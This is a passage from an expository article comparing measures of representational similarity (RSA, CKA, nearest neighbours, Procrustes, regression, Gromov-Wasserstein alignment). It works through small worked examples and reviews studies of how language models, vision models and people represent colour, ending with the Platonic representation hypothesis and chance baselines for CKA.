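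Each network had three hidden units (the units between input and output) and learned to name the colour category. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks per encoding from different random weights. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of the 627 samples, which gave 196,251 distances. They then correlated these distances between networks. The correlations were always above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings. They were somewhat lower between the sequential networks and the rest.

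The figure of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because several of the input encodings were already fairly similar. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to arrange the samples differently, but the real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was almost uncorrelated with the others.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used only the real encoding (now with all 61 readings) and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with distances in the inputs at only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were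 not just copying their inputs. Ten more networks with five hidden units each, trained from different random weights, had similar correlations with one another, 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

But the correlation between the real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time. They may be right, but this was the only comparison in the second experiment between systems with really different inputs, and it gave the weakest agreement. The experiment therefore supports the claim about size much better than the claim about senses.

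The shared labels also account for some of the agreement. Two networks could each squeeze the five categories into five tight clusters, with the placement of clusters in one network independent of their placement in the other. In both networks, distances would be close to zero within a category and large between categories. If the distances between clusters average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the expected correlation between the two networks' distances is about 0.7, even though blue being closer to purple than to yellow in one network makes this no more likely in the other. A researcher interested in how the colors are arranged should compare the distances between categories separately.

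### Does the same geometry mean the same thing?

Churchland welcomed the method as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He stopped requiring identical content and asked only for similar content, which a comparison of distances could measure. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts the debate, including Fodor and Lepore's 1999 reply that Churchland had missed the point. They were asking whether spaces that match in geometry also match in meaning, and had never doubted that someone could find a formula for comparing spaces of different dimensions.

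In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same coordinates in both spaces, yet the two people represent it differently. In another example, one person's space has a dimension for loyalty and the other's doesn't. The similarity between their concepts of a dog then depends on how much weight loyalty gets, and Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to set that weight.

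The dog example is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's method than it first appears, because the method compares the positions of hundreds of points, each labelled with the stimulus that produced it. Size and speed are very unlikely to arrange hundreds of animals in the same pattern as usefulness and furriness. Some later methods, including some applied to colour, try to match the points from the distances alone, without using the labels.

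But properties often go together, so the distances in two networks can match without coincidence even when the networks represent different properties. Suppose two networks see tomatoes at every stage of ripeness, and one arranges them by redness and the other by softness. Redder tomatoes are usually softer, so the distances match well and the comparison can't distinguish the two properties. Adding a tomato variety that stays green when ripe would separate them. Fodor and Lepore are therefore right that geometry alone doesn't fix meaning, although well-chosen stimuli can rule out many of the alternatives.

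### Five measures and three colours

Researchers now have dozens of similarity measures, many of which build on the idea of comparing relations between points. A small example shows how they differ. Each of three networks has two units and sees three patches:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Network B | (0, 0) | (0, 6) | (−8, 0) |
| Network C | (0, 0) | (12, 0) | (0, 4) |

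B is A rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. C is A with the first axis stretched fourfold. In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation tables of two networks. Their i-th rows, xᵢ and yᵢ, belong to the same patch. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** is the descendant of Laakso and Cottrell's method:

RSA = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of patches

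Here d is a distance. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that neuroscientists adopted the method because comparing distances does not require a mapping between, say, the cells of a brain region and the units of a model, as comparing activity patterns directly would. In A, the distances for red–green, red–blue and green–blue are 3, 4 and 5. In B they are 6, 8 and 10, so the correlation with A is exactly 1. In C they are 12, 4 and 12.65, and the correlation with A falls to 0.07.

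RSA is a family of measures because, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, the analyst has to choose both the distance and the kind of correlation. With ordinary straight-line distance and ordinary correlation, RSA is unaffected by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, would give 0.5 for A and C instead of 0.07. Another popular distance between two patches is one minus the correlation of their activations across units. According to Klabunde and colleagues, reordering the units still doesn't affect that version, but some rotations change it.

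**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares inner products instead of distances. The researcher first centres both tables by subtracting each column's average. In the linear version, the score is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The top of the fraction sums the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this is equivalent to comparing the two networks' tables of inner products between patches. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and, like RSA with straight-line distance, is unchanged by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. It is 1 for A and B and 0.72 for A and C.

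**Mutual nearest neighbours** asks only which patches are close to which. If N(i) is the set of the k patches nearest to patch i, the score is:

mutual nearest neighbours = average over all patches of (number of patches in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this measure ignores any change that preserves the sets of neighbours, including changes that bend the space. With k = 1, the score for A and B is 1. The patch nearest to red is green in A but blue in C. In both networks, red is the nearest neighbour of green and of blue, so the score for A and C is 2/3. That is not far above the 1/2 that unrelated networks would score on average with three patches. All such measures need a baseline of this kind.

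**Procrustes distance** rotates one network onto the other and measures what is left over:

Procrustes distance = smallest possible value of ‖XQ − Y‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection, so rotating or reflecting a table doesn't change the distance. Shifting a table doesn't change it either if the researcher centres both tables first, but rescaling does. A distance of zero means a perfect match. Without centring, the best rotation of A onto B still leaves green short by 3 and blue short by 4, for a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing each table by its size beforehand would reduce this to zero. The distance between A and C is 9, all of it due to green. The basic version requires both networks to have the same number of units, though a researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower table.

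**Linear regression** predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units:

R² = 1 − (smallest possible value of ‖X − YB‖²) / ‖X‖²

B can be any table of weights, and the researcher again centres X and Y first. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction. B can undo any invertible linear map of Y, so applying such a map to the predicting network doesn't change the score. For example, A can be predicted from C by dividing the first unit by four, so R² is 1. In the predicted network, only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged. Predicting X from Y can therefore give a different score from predicting Y from X, and *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses a version that fits both directions.

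| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance, ordinary correlation) | 1 | 0.07 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.72 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a match) | 5 | 9 |
| Linear regression, predicting A | 1 | 1 |

Whether A and C have the same representation of the three colours depends entirely on whether stretching an axis counts as a real difference.

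### Choosing which differences to ignore

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should state this choice as part of their claim. They arrange the most common options in a hierarchy, in which each level allows everything the previous one did and more:

- An isometry, h′ = Qh + t, rotates or reflects the activations and shifts them by a constant vector t. It preserves all distances.
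- A similarity, h′ = sQh + t, can also enlarge or shrink the whole space by a factor s. It preserves angles and the ratios between distances.
- An affine map, h′ = Ah + t, can use any invertible matrix A, so it can also stretch some directions more than others. It preserves straight lines but not angles or distances.

B is related to A by a similarity, and C is related to A only by an affine map. Yao and colleagues classify measures by the broadest class of transformations that leaves their scores unchanged. Procrustes distance does not change under isometries, but it can change under other similarities. Linear CKA and nearest-neighbour measures do not change under any similarity. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each network's units that correlate most strongly with each other, does not change under any affine map.

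A more permissive level makes a match easier to find but less informative. Yao and colleagues also set a lower limit on permissiveness. A claim about a network's function must survive any transformation that the architecture allows and that leaves the function unchanged. In attention, queries and keys can undergo any invertible linear map, so distances and angles between keys cannot alone support a claim about the function.

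The same rule gives a misleading result for A and C. Suppose their two units belong to a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer could turn A into C by multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4. The two networks would give identical outputs for every input, yet the correlation between their distances would be 0.07. In such a layer, a low RSA score doesn't establish that the networks compute different things.

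Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. An earlier group had argued that it should, because the next layer's weights can always undo such a map. (Researchers use a related idea when they connect part of one network to part of another with a linear layer.) Kornblith and colleagues disagree because training is sensitive to scale, and tends to learn first along the directions in which the data vary most. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, but stretching them does. In practice, networks trained from different seeds had similar directions of greatest variation. A measure that ignores stretching would give the same score to two networks that match only in these major directions and two that match only in minor ones.

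"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks with the same architecture but different seeds. For each layer of one network, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. Linear CKA had no such advantage in transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and one version of CCA did slightly better.

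Yao and colleagues can accept these results. They agree that the geometry of a trained network is a fact about that network, but they think it reflects the network's particular weights and how training produced them rather than the function it computes. Anyone who wants to generalise from the geometry has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs. Kornblith and colleagues provide some evidence that it is for image networks. So a low CKA score between two ordinary training runs probably reflects a difference in what training produced, although in principle an engineer could create the same score by rescaling a few units.

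The right level also depends on what a researcher means by sharing a concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that the transformations a measure ignores determine the kind of predictor for which it compares the representations. If sharing blue means that a linear probe can read it, then C is as good as A. For example, a probe that detects green in A by checking whether the first unit exceeds 1.5 works in C with a threshold of 6. If sharing blue means that blue has the same neighbours in both networks, the stretching matters, because red's nearest neighbour has changed from green to blue.

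A probe from one network and a steering direction from another may differ only because the networks use different coordinates. In A, the step from green to blue is (−3, 4), and a probe with weights (−3, 4) also separates the two colours. In C, the step becomes (−12, 4), but the probe that gives the same scores as before has weights (−0.75, 4), because the weights must shrink where the activations grow. The step and the probe weights now differ in direction by 61 degrees. Yao and colleagues prove that without a choice of geometry there is no general way to convert probe weights into a steering direction to add to the activations.

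### When the test cannot fail

Affine maps have a more basic problem, which is that with few samples they fit anything. Imagine a fourth network, D, that has the same triangle as A but with the colours in the wrong places. It puts red at (0, 4), green at (0, 0) and blue at (3, 0). The distances for red–green, red–blue and green–blue are now 4, 5 and 3, and their correlation with those of A is −0.5. Yet this affine map takes A to D exactly:

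(x, y) → (0.75y, 4 − 1.33x − y), where 1.33 stands for 4/3

Green, for instance, goes from (3, 0) to (0, 4 − 4) = (0, 0). An affine map in two dimensions has six adjustable numbers, four for the matrix and two for the shift, and three target points impose six conditions. So as long as the three points of A don't lie on a line, an affine map can send them to any other three points, not just D's. By this standard, all two-unit networks that don't place red, green and blue on a line have the same representation of those colors.

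With a fourth colour, the fit can fail. Suppose A has yellow at (3, 4). The map above places yellow at (3, −4) in D. If D has it at (3, 4) instead, no affine map fits all four colours.

Real layers are much wider, so comparing them takes many more samples. In a layer of 500 units, an affine map can send 501 patches to any positions, unless the patches happen to lie in a smaller subspace. Kornblith and colleagues prove the corresponding result for measures whose scores stay the same under any invertible linear map. Such a measure gives every representation the same score if the layer has at least as many units as there are samples and no sample's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Some image networks have layers with more units than there are pictures in the training set, so a useful comparison would need more pictures than the network was trained on.

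Even with enough samples to avoid an exact fit, researchers need to test the map on new patches, just as they would a probe. If a map fitted to 2,000 patches also predicts the activations for 500 new ones, the two networks' activations match up to an affine transformation, though distances between activations may still differ from one network to the other.

The choice of level therefore affects the claim that networks are converging on a common representation. Yao and colleagues note that the claim is generally false under isometries for networks with different widths and objectives, but can become nearly trivial under arbitrary linear maps on a finite sample. Most published tests operate close to the level of similarities.

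## What have studies of colour found?

Colour allows researchers to compare a network with people as well as with another network, because psychologists have long measured how people arrange colours. The main human references are:

- CIELAB, a coordinate system with one number for lightness, one for the position between green and red, and one for the position between blue and yellow. Distances in it approximate how different two colours look. According to Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions.
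- Naming surveys, which record the words people use for standard colour samples such as Munsell chips.
- Similarity judgements, in which people rate how different two colours look.

These references don't always match. A scale that measures barely visible colour differences well may poorly predict whether people find blue closer to orange or to green.

### Models that have only read about colour

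Anything a language model trained only on text learns about how colours look comes from how people write about them. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that such models still recover part of the layout of the CIELAB colour space, according to Igali and Shamoi's *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026).

Loyola and colleagues ran a broader test on six models from 2023 and 2024, five text-only and one that also takes images. They mainly used 8,521 descriptions, such as "dark green", that participants in a naming study had written for particular colours in ten languages. They ran each description through each model and averaged the activations over its tokens. At every layer, they used a version of CKA to compare the similarities between descriptions with the CIELAB distances between the colours described.

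The scores were only about 0.0 to 0.2. They peaked between layers 0 and 6 and had dropped by about 80% at the last layer. At layer 0, the model has looked up a vector for each token but not yet combined them. In a check on up to 1,000 English descriptions, scores for all five text-only models peaked at layer 0 or 1, so most of the match with human perception seems to come from the vectors for individual words.

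A score of 0.2 is still above chance, since shuffled data scored close to zero. The descriptions limit how high the score can go. Two shades both named "light blue" have different CIELAB coordinates but produce identical activations, so even a model that captured human vision perfectly couldn't score 1. Vague names lower this limit further. English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41 at the best layer, depending on the model, while those without one, such as "dull teal" or "shark skin", scored 0.07 to 0.10.

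Agreement was higher when Loyola and colleagues compared a model's arrangement of the same colours in two languages. Scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and were usually highest at the start of the network. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn an arrangement that is partly universal across languages but reflects how people talk about colours more than how colours look. These scores measure agreement within one model, not between separately trained models. Some of the agreement may come from spelling, because related languages share pieces of words, as in "violet" and "violett".

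Despite the poor match with CIELAB, a linear probe on layer 6 of one model, Mistral-7B, could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Loyola and colleagues write that accuracy was highest at exactly the layer where the match with CIELAB peaked, but their tables put Mistral's peak match at layer 0. In general, geometric measures were only weakly linked to probe accuracy. Of 120 correlations between them, 12.5% were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

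A probe needs only one direction, so it can succeed even when a network doesn't arrange colours as people do. For example, a layer with two units might put red at (1, 0), orange at (1, 10), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (−1, 10). A probe that checks whether the first number is positive separates warm from cool perfectly. But red is 2 away from green and 10 away from orange, while to most people red looks much more like orange. A high probe score is therefore evidence that a network carries information about colour, but not that it arranges colours as people do. Warm versus cool is also a coarse distinction, which a probe can make without separating blue from green.

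### Models that see colour

Image networks receive the colour itself, so they might agree better with people and with each other. Igali and Shamoi tested eleven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. They showed each encoder 330 Munsell chips, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. As the human reference, they used COLIBRI, a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so turquoise can belong partly to blue and partly to green.

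The encoders scored similarly when Igali and Shamoi tested only for categories. They used an algorithm to sort each encoder's vectors into clusters, then compared the clusters with the main human category of each chip. On a scale where random sorting scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, all eleven encoders scored between 0.27 and 0.36 for the spheres, with overlapping margins of error.

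The graded comparison separated the encoders. It correlated the distances between colour chips in each encoder with the differences between the chips' COLIBRI memberships, and the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. The two highest came from masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

Some of this agreement could arise simply because both the encoder and COLIBRI follow ordinary colour distance. To remove that part, Igali and Shamoi calculated a partial correlation:

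p = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

r₁ is the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI, r₂ between the encoder and CIELAB, and r₃ between COLIBRI and CIELAB. With made-up values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, p is (0.6 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.32, so controlling for CIELAB removes nearly half of the original correlation. In the real data for spheres, the masked autoencoders had a partial correlation of about 0.46, no other encoder exceeded 0.28, and one was roughly zero.

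The choice of pictures also affected the scores. One version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.40 on flat patches and 0.56 on spheres. Flat patches are unlike the photographs in its training data, so a low score on them may be due more to the test than to how the network handles colour in ordinary scenes.

Igali and Shamoi fitted two probes to each encoder's representations of photographs, one for the colour of the main object and another for the colour of the background. The object probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the background probe in encoders trained with captions, but the gap was 2 points or less in masked autoencoders. Two networks could therefore both contain readable information about blue, while one mainly encodes that the car is blue and the other that there is blue in the picture.

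Studies using different human references have found different networks to be closest to people, so masked autoencoders may not be the best match to human colour perception in general. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's similarity judgements and, by Igali and Shamoi's account, found that CLIP matched the fine detail most closely. In Igali and Shamoi's own test, the two original CLIP models ranked in the middle and lower part. The two studies also used different sets of networks and different methods, so the human reference may not explain the whole discrepancy.

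### Do networks form the same colour categories?

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tested 28 networks with an odd-one-out task. A linear classifier on top of each network first learned to pick the odd colour out of four pictures of the same shape. Akbarinia then gave it trials with no correct answer, such as two turquoise shapes, one typical blue shape and one typical green shape. If the classifier picks green as the odd one out, that counts as a vote for turquoise being blue. Akbarinia determined the category of each colour chip from trials with all 28 pairs of eight colours.

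For 209 colour chips, two networks trained only to recognise objects matched human colour names up to 76% of the time. CLIP matched them up to 89% of the time when the test used only its vision layers, and up to 95% when it chose between phrases such as "This is a blue shape". Akbarinia concludes that most human colour categorisation doesn't depend on language, although language helps to shape it.

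Both halves of that conclusion need caution. Assigning each chip to the nearest typical colour by its red, green and blue values gives 68% agreement, so 76% is a modest gain. However, this simple rule did far worse when Akbarinia counted only confident answers. CLIP's advantage may come partly from training on more pictures, since it learned from about 400 million captioned pictures and the object-recognition networks learned from 1.5 million.

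The other 24 networks provide a cleaner comparison because they had the same architecture and learned from the same set of about four million pictures, mostly of indoor scenes. Each learned a different task, and their best agreement with human categories ranged from 16% to 82%. Agreement was high for networks that classified objects or scenes, intermediate for those that estimated depth or other three-dimensional properties, and low for those that found edges in the flat image. So even with the same data and architecture, networks can divide up colours very differently if they learn different tasks.

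Akbarinia argues that some of the disagreement comes from picking a single winning colour for each chip. Before that step, the method produces a table of how often each colour beats each other colour. Across the layers of the CLIP and object-recognition networks, these tables had an average correlation of 0.63, while the winning colours matched 54% of the time. A correlation and a percentage are on different scales, so these numbers alone don't show that the tables are more alike than the winners. But the argument is plausible, because a tiny difference in the table can move a borderline turquoise from blue to green.

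Akbarinia's results also appear to conflict with those of Igali and Shamoi, who found the closest graded match in networks trained to reconstruct pictures. Akbarinia found no human-like categories in networks trained to copy pictures or remove noise from them. Filling in a hidden region may require more knowledge of objects than copying a visible one, which could explain the difference. The difference could equally come from the architectures, the training pictures or the tests. To find out, researchers would need to run both tests on the same networks.

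### Matching colours without labels

Unlike representational similarity analysis, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment doesn't assume that blue in one system corresponds to blue in the other. The researcher gives an algorithm two tables of distances between colours, one from each system, with the colour names removed. The algorithm searches for the pairing of colours that makes the tables agree best, and the researcher then checks whether it paired blue with blue.

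Networks A and D from the earlier example show how this works. In A, the distances for red–green, red–blue and green–blue are 3, 4 and 5. In D, they are 4, 5 and 3. If each colour is paired with its namesake, the squared differences sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If A's red is paired with D's green, A's green with D's blue, and A's blue with D's red, all three distances match and the sum is zero. The algorithm would choose this second pairing and report that the two triangles are identical, even though no colour is paired with its namesake.

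With 93 colours, the number of possible one-to-one pairings has 145 digits, so nobody can try them all. The method instead allows partial matches and minimises this cost:

cost = sum over all i, j, k and l of (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one system, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ is the strength of the match between i and k, and the strengths for each colour add up to the same total. If i is matched with k and j with l, any difference between the two distances adds to the overall mismatch. The algorithm improves an initial guess step by step, but it can get stuck in a mediocre solution, so researchers run it hundreds of times and keep the result with the lowest mismatch.

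The method only works if the arrangement is irregular enough. If three colours formed a triangle with equal sides, all six possible pairings would match the distances perfectly, and the algorithm would have no basis for pairing red with red. Alignment can therefore fail because of symmetry or noisy data as well as a real difference, so a good experiment includes comparisons that should succeed.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, ran such an experiment on people. They collected similarity judgements for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. Each person rated only a small share of the colour pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time into one table of distances. They repeated each type of comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

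| Groups compared | Correlation of distances (one example) | Colours matched exactly (average) | Correct colour among the five best matches (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The colour-blind groups aligned with each other at least as well as the typical groups did, so their answers were not simply too noisy to align. Kawakita and colleagues think the two populations failed to align with each other because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. A correlation of 0.66 would not have revealed this failure, because in the researchers' simulations, pairs of tables with correlations of about 0.7 matched anywhere from almost perfectly to no better than chance.

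The two groups used slightly different rating scales and saw the colours in different positions on the screen, which might explain a little of the mismatch. In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, stresses that the study compares groups and can't show how individual people differ. The team estimates that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

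Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience of colour, partly because a language model can pass the same test.

### GPT-4's answers about colour

Researchers had asked language models to judge colours before that study appeared. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues found that similarity ratings from GPT models reproduce the colour wheel (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*). Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs of the same 93 colours (*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, 2023). They gave each colour as a HEX code, a six-character code for its amounts of red, green and blue.

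The alignment correctly matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colours with those of people with typical vision, compared with 11.8% of GPT-3.5's. Here the researchers averaged the answers of all 426 people, which reduces the noise, so GPT-4's result doesn't mean it is more humanlike than the human groups that matched at 51%.

CIELAB's distances had a correlation of 0.71 with the human judgements, not far below GPT-4's 0.77, but the alignment matched surprisingly few of its colours (4.3%). A language model that arranged colours exactly as people judge them would still differ from CIELAB in detail, so part of the low score in Loyola and colleagues' study may come from using CIELAB as the reference.

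The experiment examined both GPT models' answers, not their activations, so it shows that GPT-4 could produce human-like judgements when asked, but not that any of its layers placed blue near violet. A network might compute the similarity of two colours only when a question requires it. That could be one reason GPT-4 succeeded while the smaller models that Loyola and colleagues examined showed only a weak match internally, though the two studies used different models with different inputs.

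For people, some evidence comes from inside the brain. In *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics reports a brain-scanning study in which each colour evoked its own spatial pattern of activity in every brain area studied. These patterns were similar across participants.

### What about blue?

Most of these experiments score the colour space as a whole, and that score depends only slightly on any one colour. A set of 93 colours has 4,278 pairs, and a single shade of blue appears in 92 of them, or about 2%. A network could put that shade in entirely the wrong place with little effect on the correlation.

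A poor overall match doesn't show that blue differs, either. The colour-blind participants mostly had trouble with red and green, and the screening didn't test for blue–yellow deficiency. Most of them can probably tell blue from yellow, though people with red–green deficiencies often confuse blue with purple. The alignment minimises the total mismatch over all 93 colours, so a mismatch among reds and greens can also cause blues to be paired with the wrong colours. The method produces a separate row of match strengths for each colour, so a researcher could report how often blues are matched to blues, but the published averages combine all the colours.

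Two systems that place every shade in the same position may still draw the boundary of blue differently. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboi*). Akbarinia's *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks* cites evidence that speakers of languages with two such words don't differ markedly from others in how well they discriminate between shades. On that evidence, a Russian speaker and an English speaker could have nearly the same colour space, even though Russian divides blue into two categories and English has one. The paper also points out that the human category of blue is disproportionately large, so the boundary can't be found just by assigning each shade to the nearest typical colour.

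Tests of categories have a different weakness. They may presuppose the category they are testing for. Akbarinia's odd-one-out task assigns every chip to one of eight options, which always include blue. The result can therefore show that a network's blue category has an unusual shape, but not that the network has no such category.

A model can also answer "blue" for reasons that have little to do with seeing or thinking of blue. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 162 CLIP-type models choose a colour for each of 100 words from a board of 480 colours, and compared the choices with those of 325 people. For abstract words, the models tended to default to the same blue region.

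Among these studies, work on single neurons comes closest to finding a concept of blue inside a network. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, showed CLIP pictures of colour names in coloured type, such as the word "red" in blue letters. They found that some neurons responded to one colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as the written word. A neuron that did this for blue would be a better candidate for the concept than one that responded only to blue pixels or only to the word "blue".

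But CLIP as a whole was poor at distinguishing the colour a word named from the colour of its letters. When Arias and colleagues asked for the colour of the letters on a white background, it gave the colour named by the word 81% of the time and the colour of the letters 17%. They identified the neurons by the pictures that activated them most, which doesn't establish that CLIP uses them to recognise colours.

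## Do high similarity scores show that networks share concepts?

The colour studies each tested a small part of what networks represent. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a much broader claim about whole layers, and its evidence comes from large sets of photographs and captions. If capable networks are coming to represent everything in the same way, that should include blue. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what produces a high similarity score.

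### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same model of the world behind them.

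Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, grouped by their performance on a standard set of visual tasks. Within each group, they calculated the average mutual-nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of each picture's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The models that did well on the most tasks were the most alike.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models, which received only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. Two models agree when two pictures are neighbours in the vision model and their captions are neighbours in the language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, the two models shared 1.6 of them on average. They leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

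"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each new task or piece of training data rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that has to do many things. A larger network can also get closer to the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which would stop large networks from using their extra capacity to develop elaborate, idiosyncratic ones.

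Huh and colleagues also derive one form that the common representation could take. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under certain assumptions, the best such network gives observations a and b this inner product:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose blue, violet and yellow each have a probability of 10%. If they were independent, any two would have a joint probability of 1%. If the joint probability of blue and violet is actually 3%, the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) is 3, and its logarithm is about 1.1. If the joint probability of blue and yellow is 0.5%, the logarithm is about −0.7. The network then represents blue as more similar to violet than to yellow simply because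 blue occurs near violet more often.

Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. The probabilities are then identical for pictures and sentences, so a vision network and a language network have the same inner products, up to a constant. As a check, Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from how often the colours occur together in small photographs. It roughly resembled both the arrangement in language models and human colour perception. Loyola and colleagues later found a much weaker match between language models and human perception, so this agreement may depend on the models and colour words chosen.

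A black-and-white camera violates the assumption, because a blue patch and a red patch of equal brightness produce the same reading. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge if their inputs contain fundamentally different information. They suggest that networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information, and found that more detailed captions raised the scores. So the hypothesis doesn't predict that Harwood's two systems would both have a concept of blue.

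### How unrelated networks can get high scores

Gröger and colleagues tested whether these scores really are evidence of convergence, starting with what two unrelated representations would score. Imagine two layers of 1,000 units each, filled with independent random numbers for 1,000 inputs. Although they have nothing in common, their linear CKA is about 0.5. With d units per layer and n inputs, the reason is as follows:

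1. The top of the CKA fraction adds up the squared relationships between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. In a finite sample, two unrelated units almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. The squared correlation averages about 1/n, and there are d² pairs, so the total is about d²/n, or 1,000.
2. The bottom compares each layer with itself. Each unit correlates perfectly with itself, which contributes d, and the accidental correlations between different units contribute about d²/n. The total is about 2,000.
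3. The score is therefore about (d²/n) / (d + d²/n), which simplifies to d/(n + d), or 0.5.

With 100,000 inputs, the same layers would score only 0.01. But researchers often use far fewer inputs. In the comparison of language and vision models that Gröger and colleagues repeated, layers had up to 8 units per input. Two random layers with that ratio would score 0.89.

The formula is only a rough guide because real activations are not independent random numbers, but the problem also affects real networks. In two families of image models tested on the same 1,024 pictures, the score needed to beat chance rose steadily with layer width. The problem remains even when the networks are related. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of two partly related representations, that CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the true relationship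 is.

Mutual nearest neighbours is much less vulnerable to this problem. If two representations of n items are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the layers' width. A score of 0.16 is therefore low in absolute terms but well above chance.

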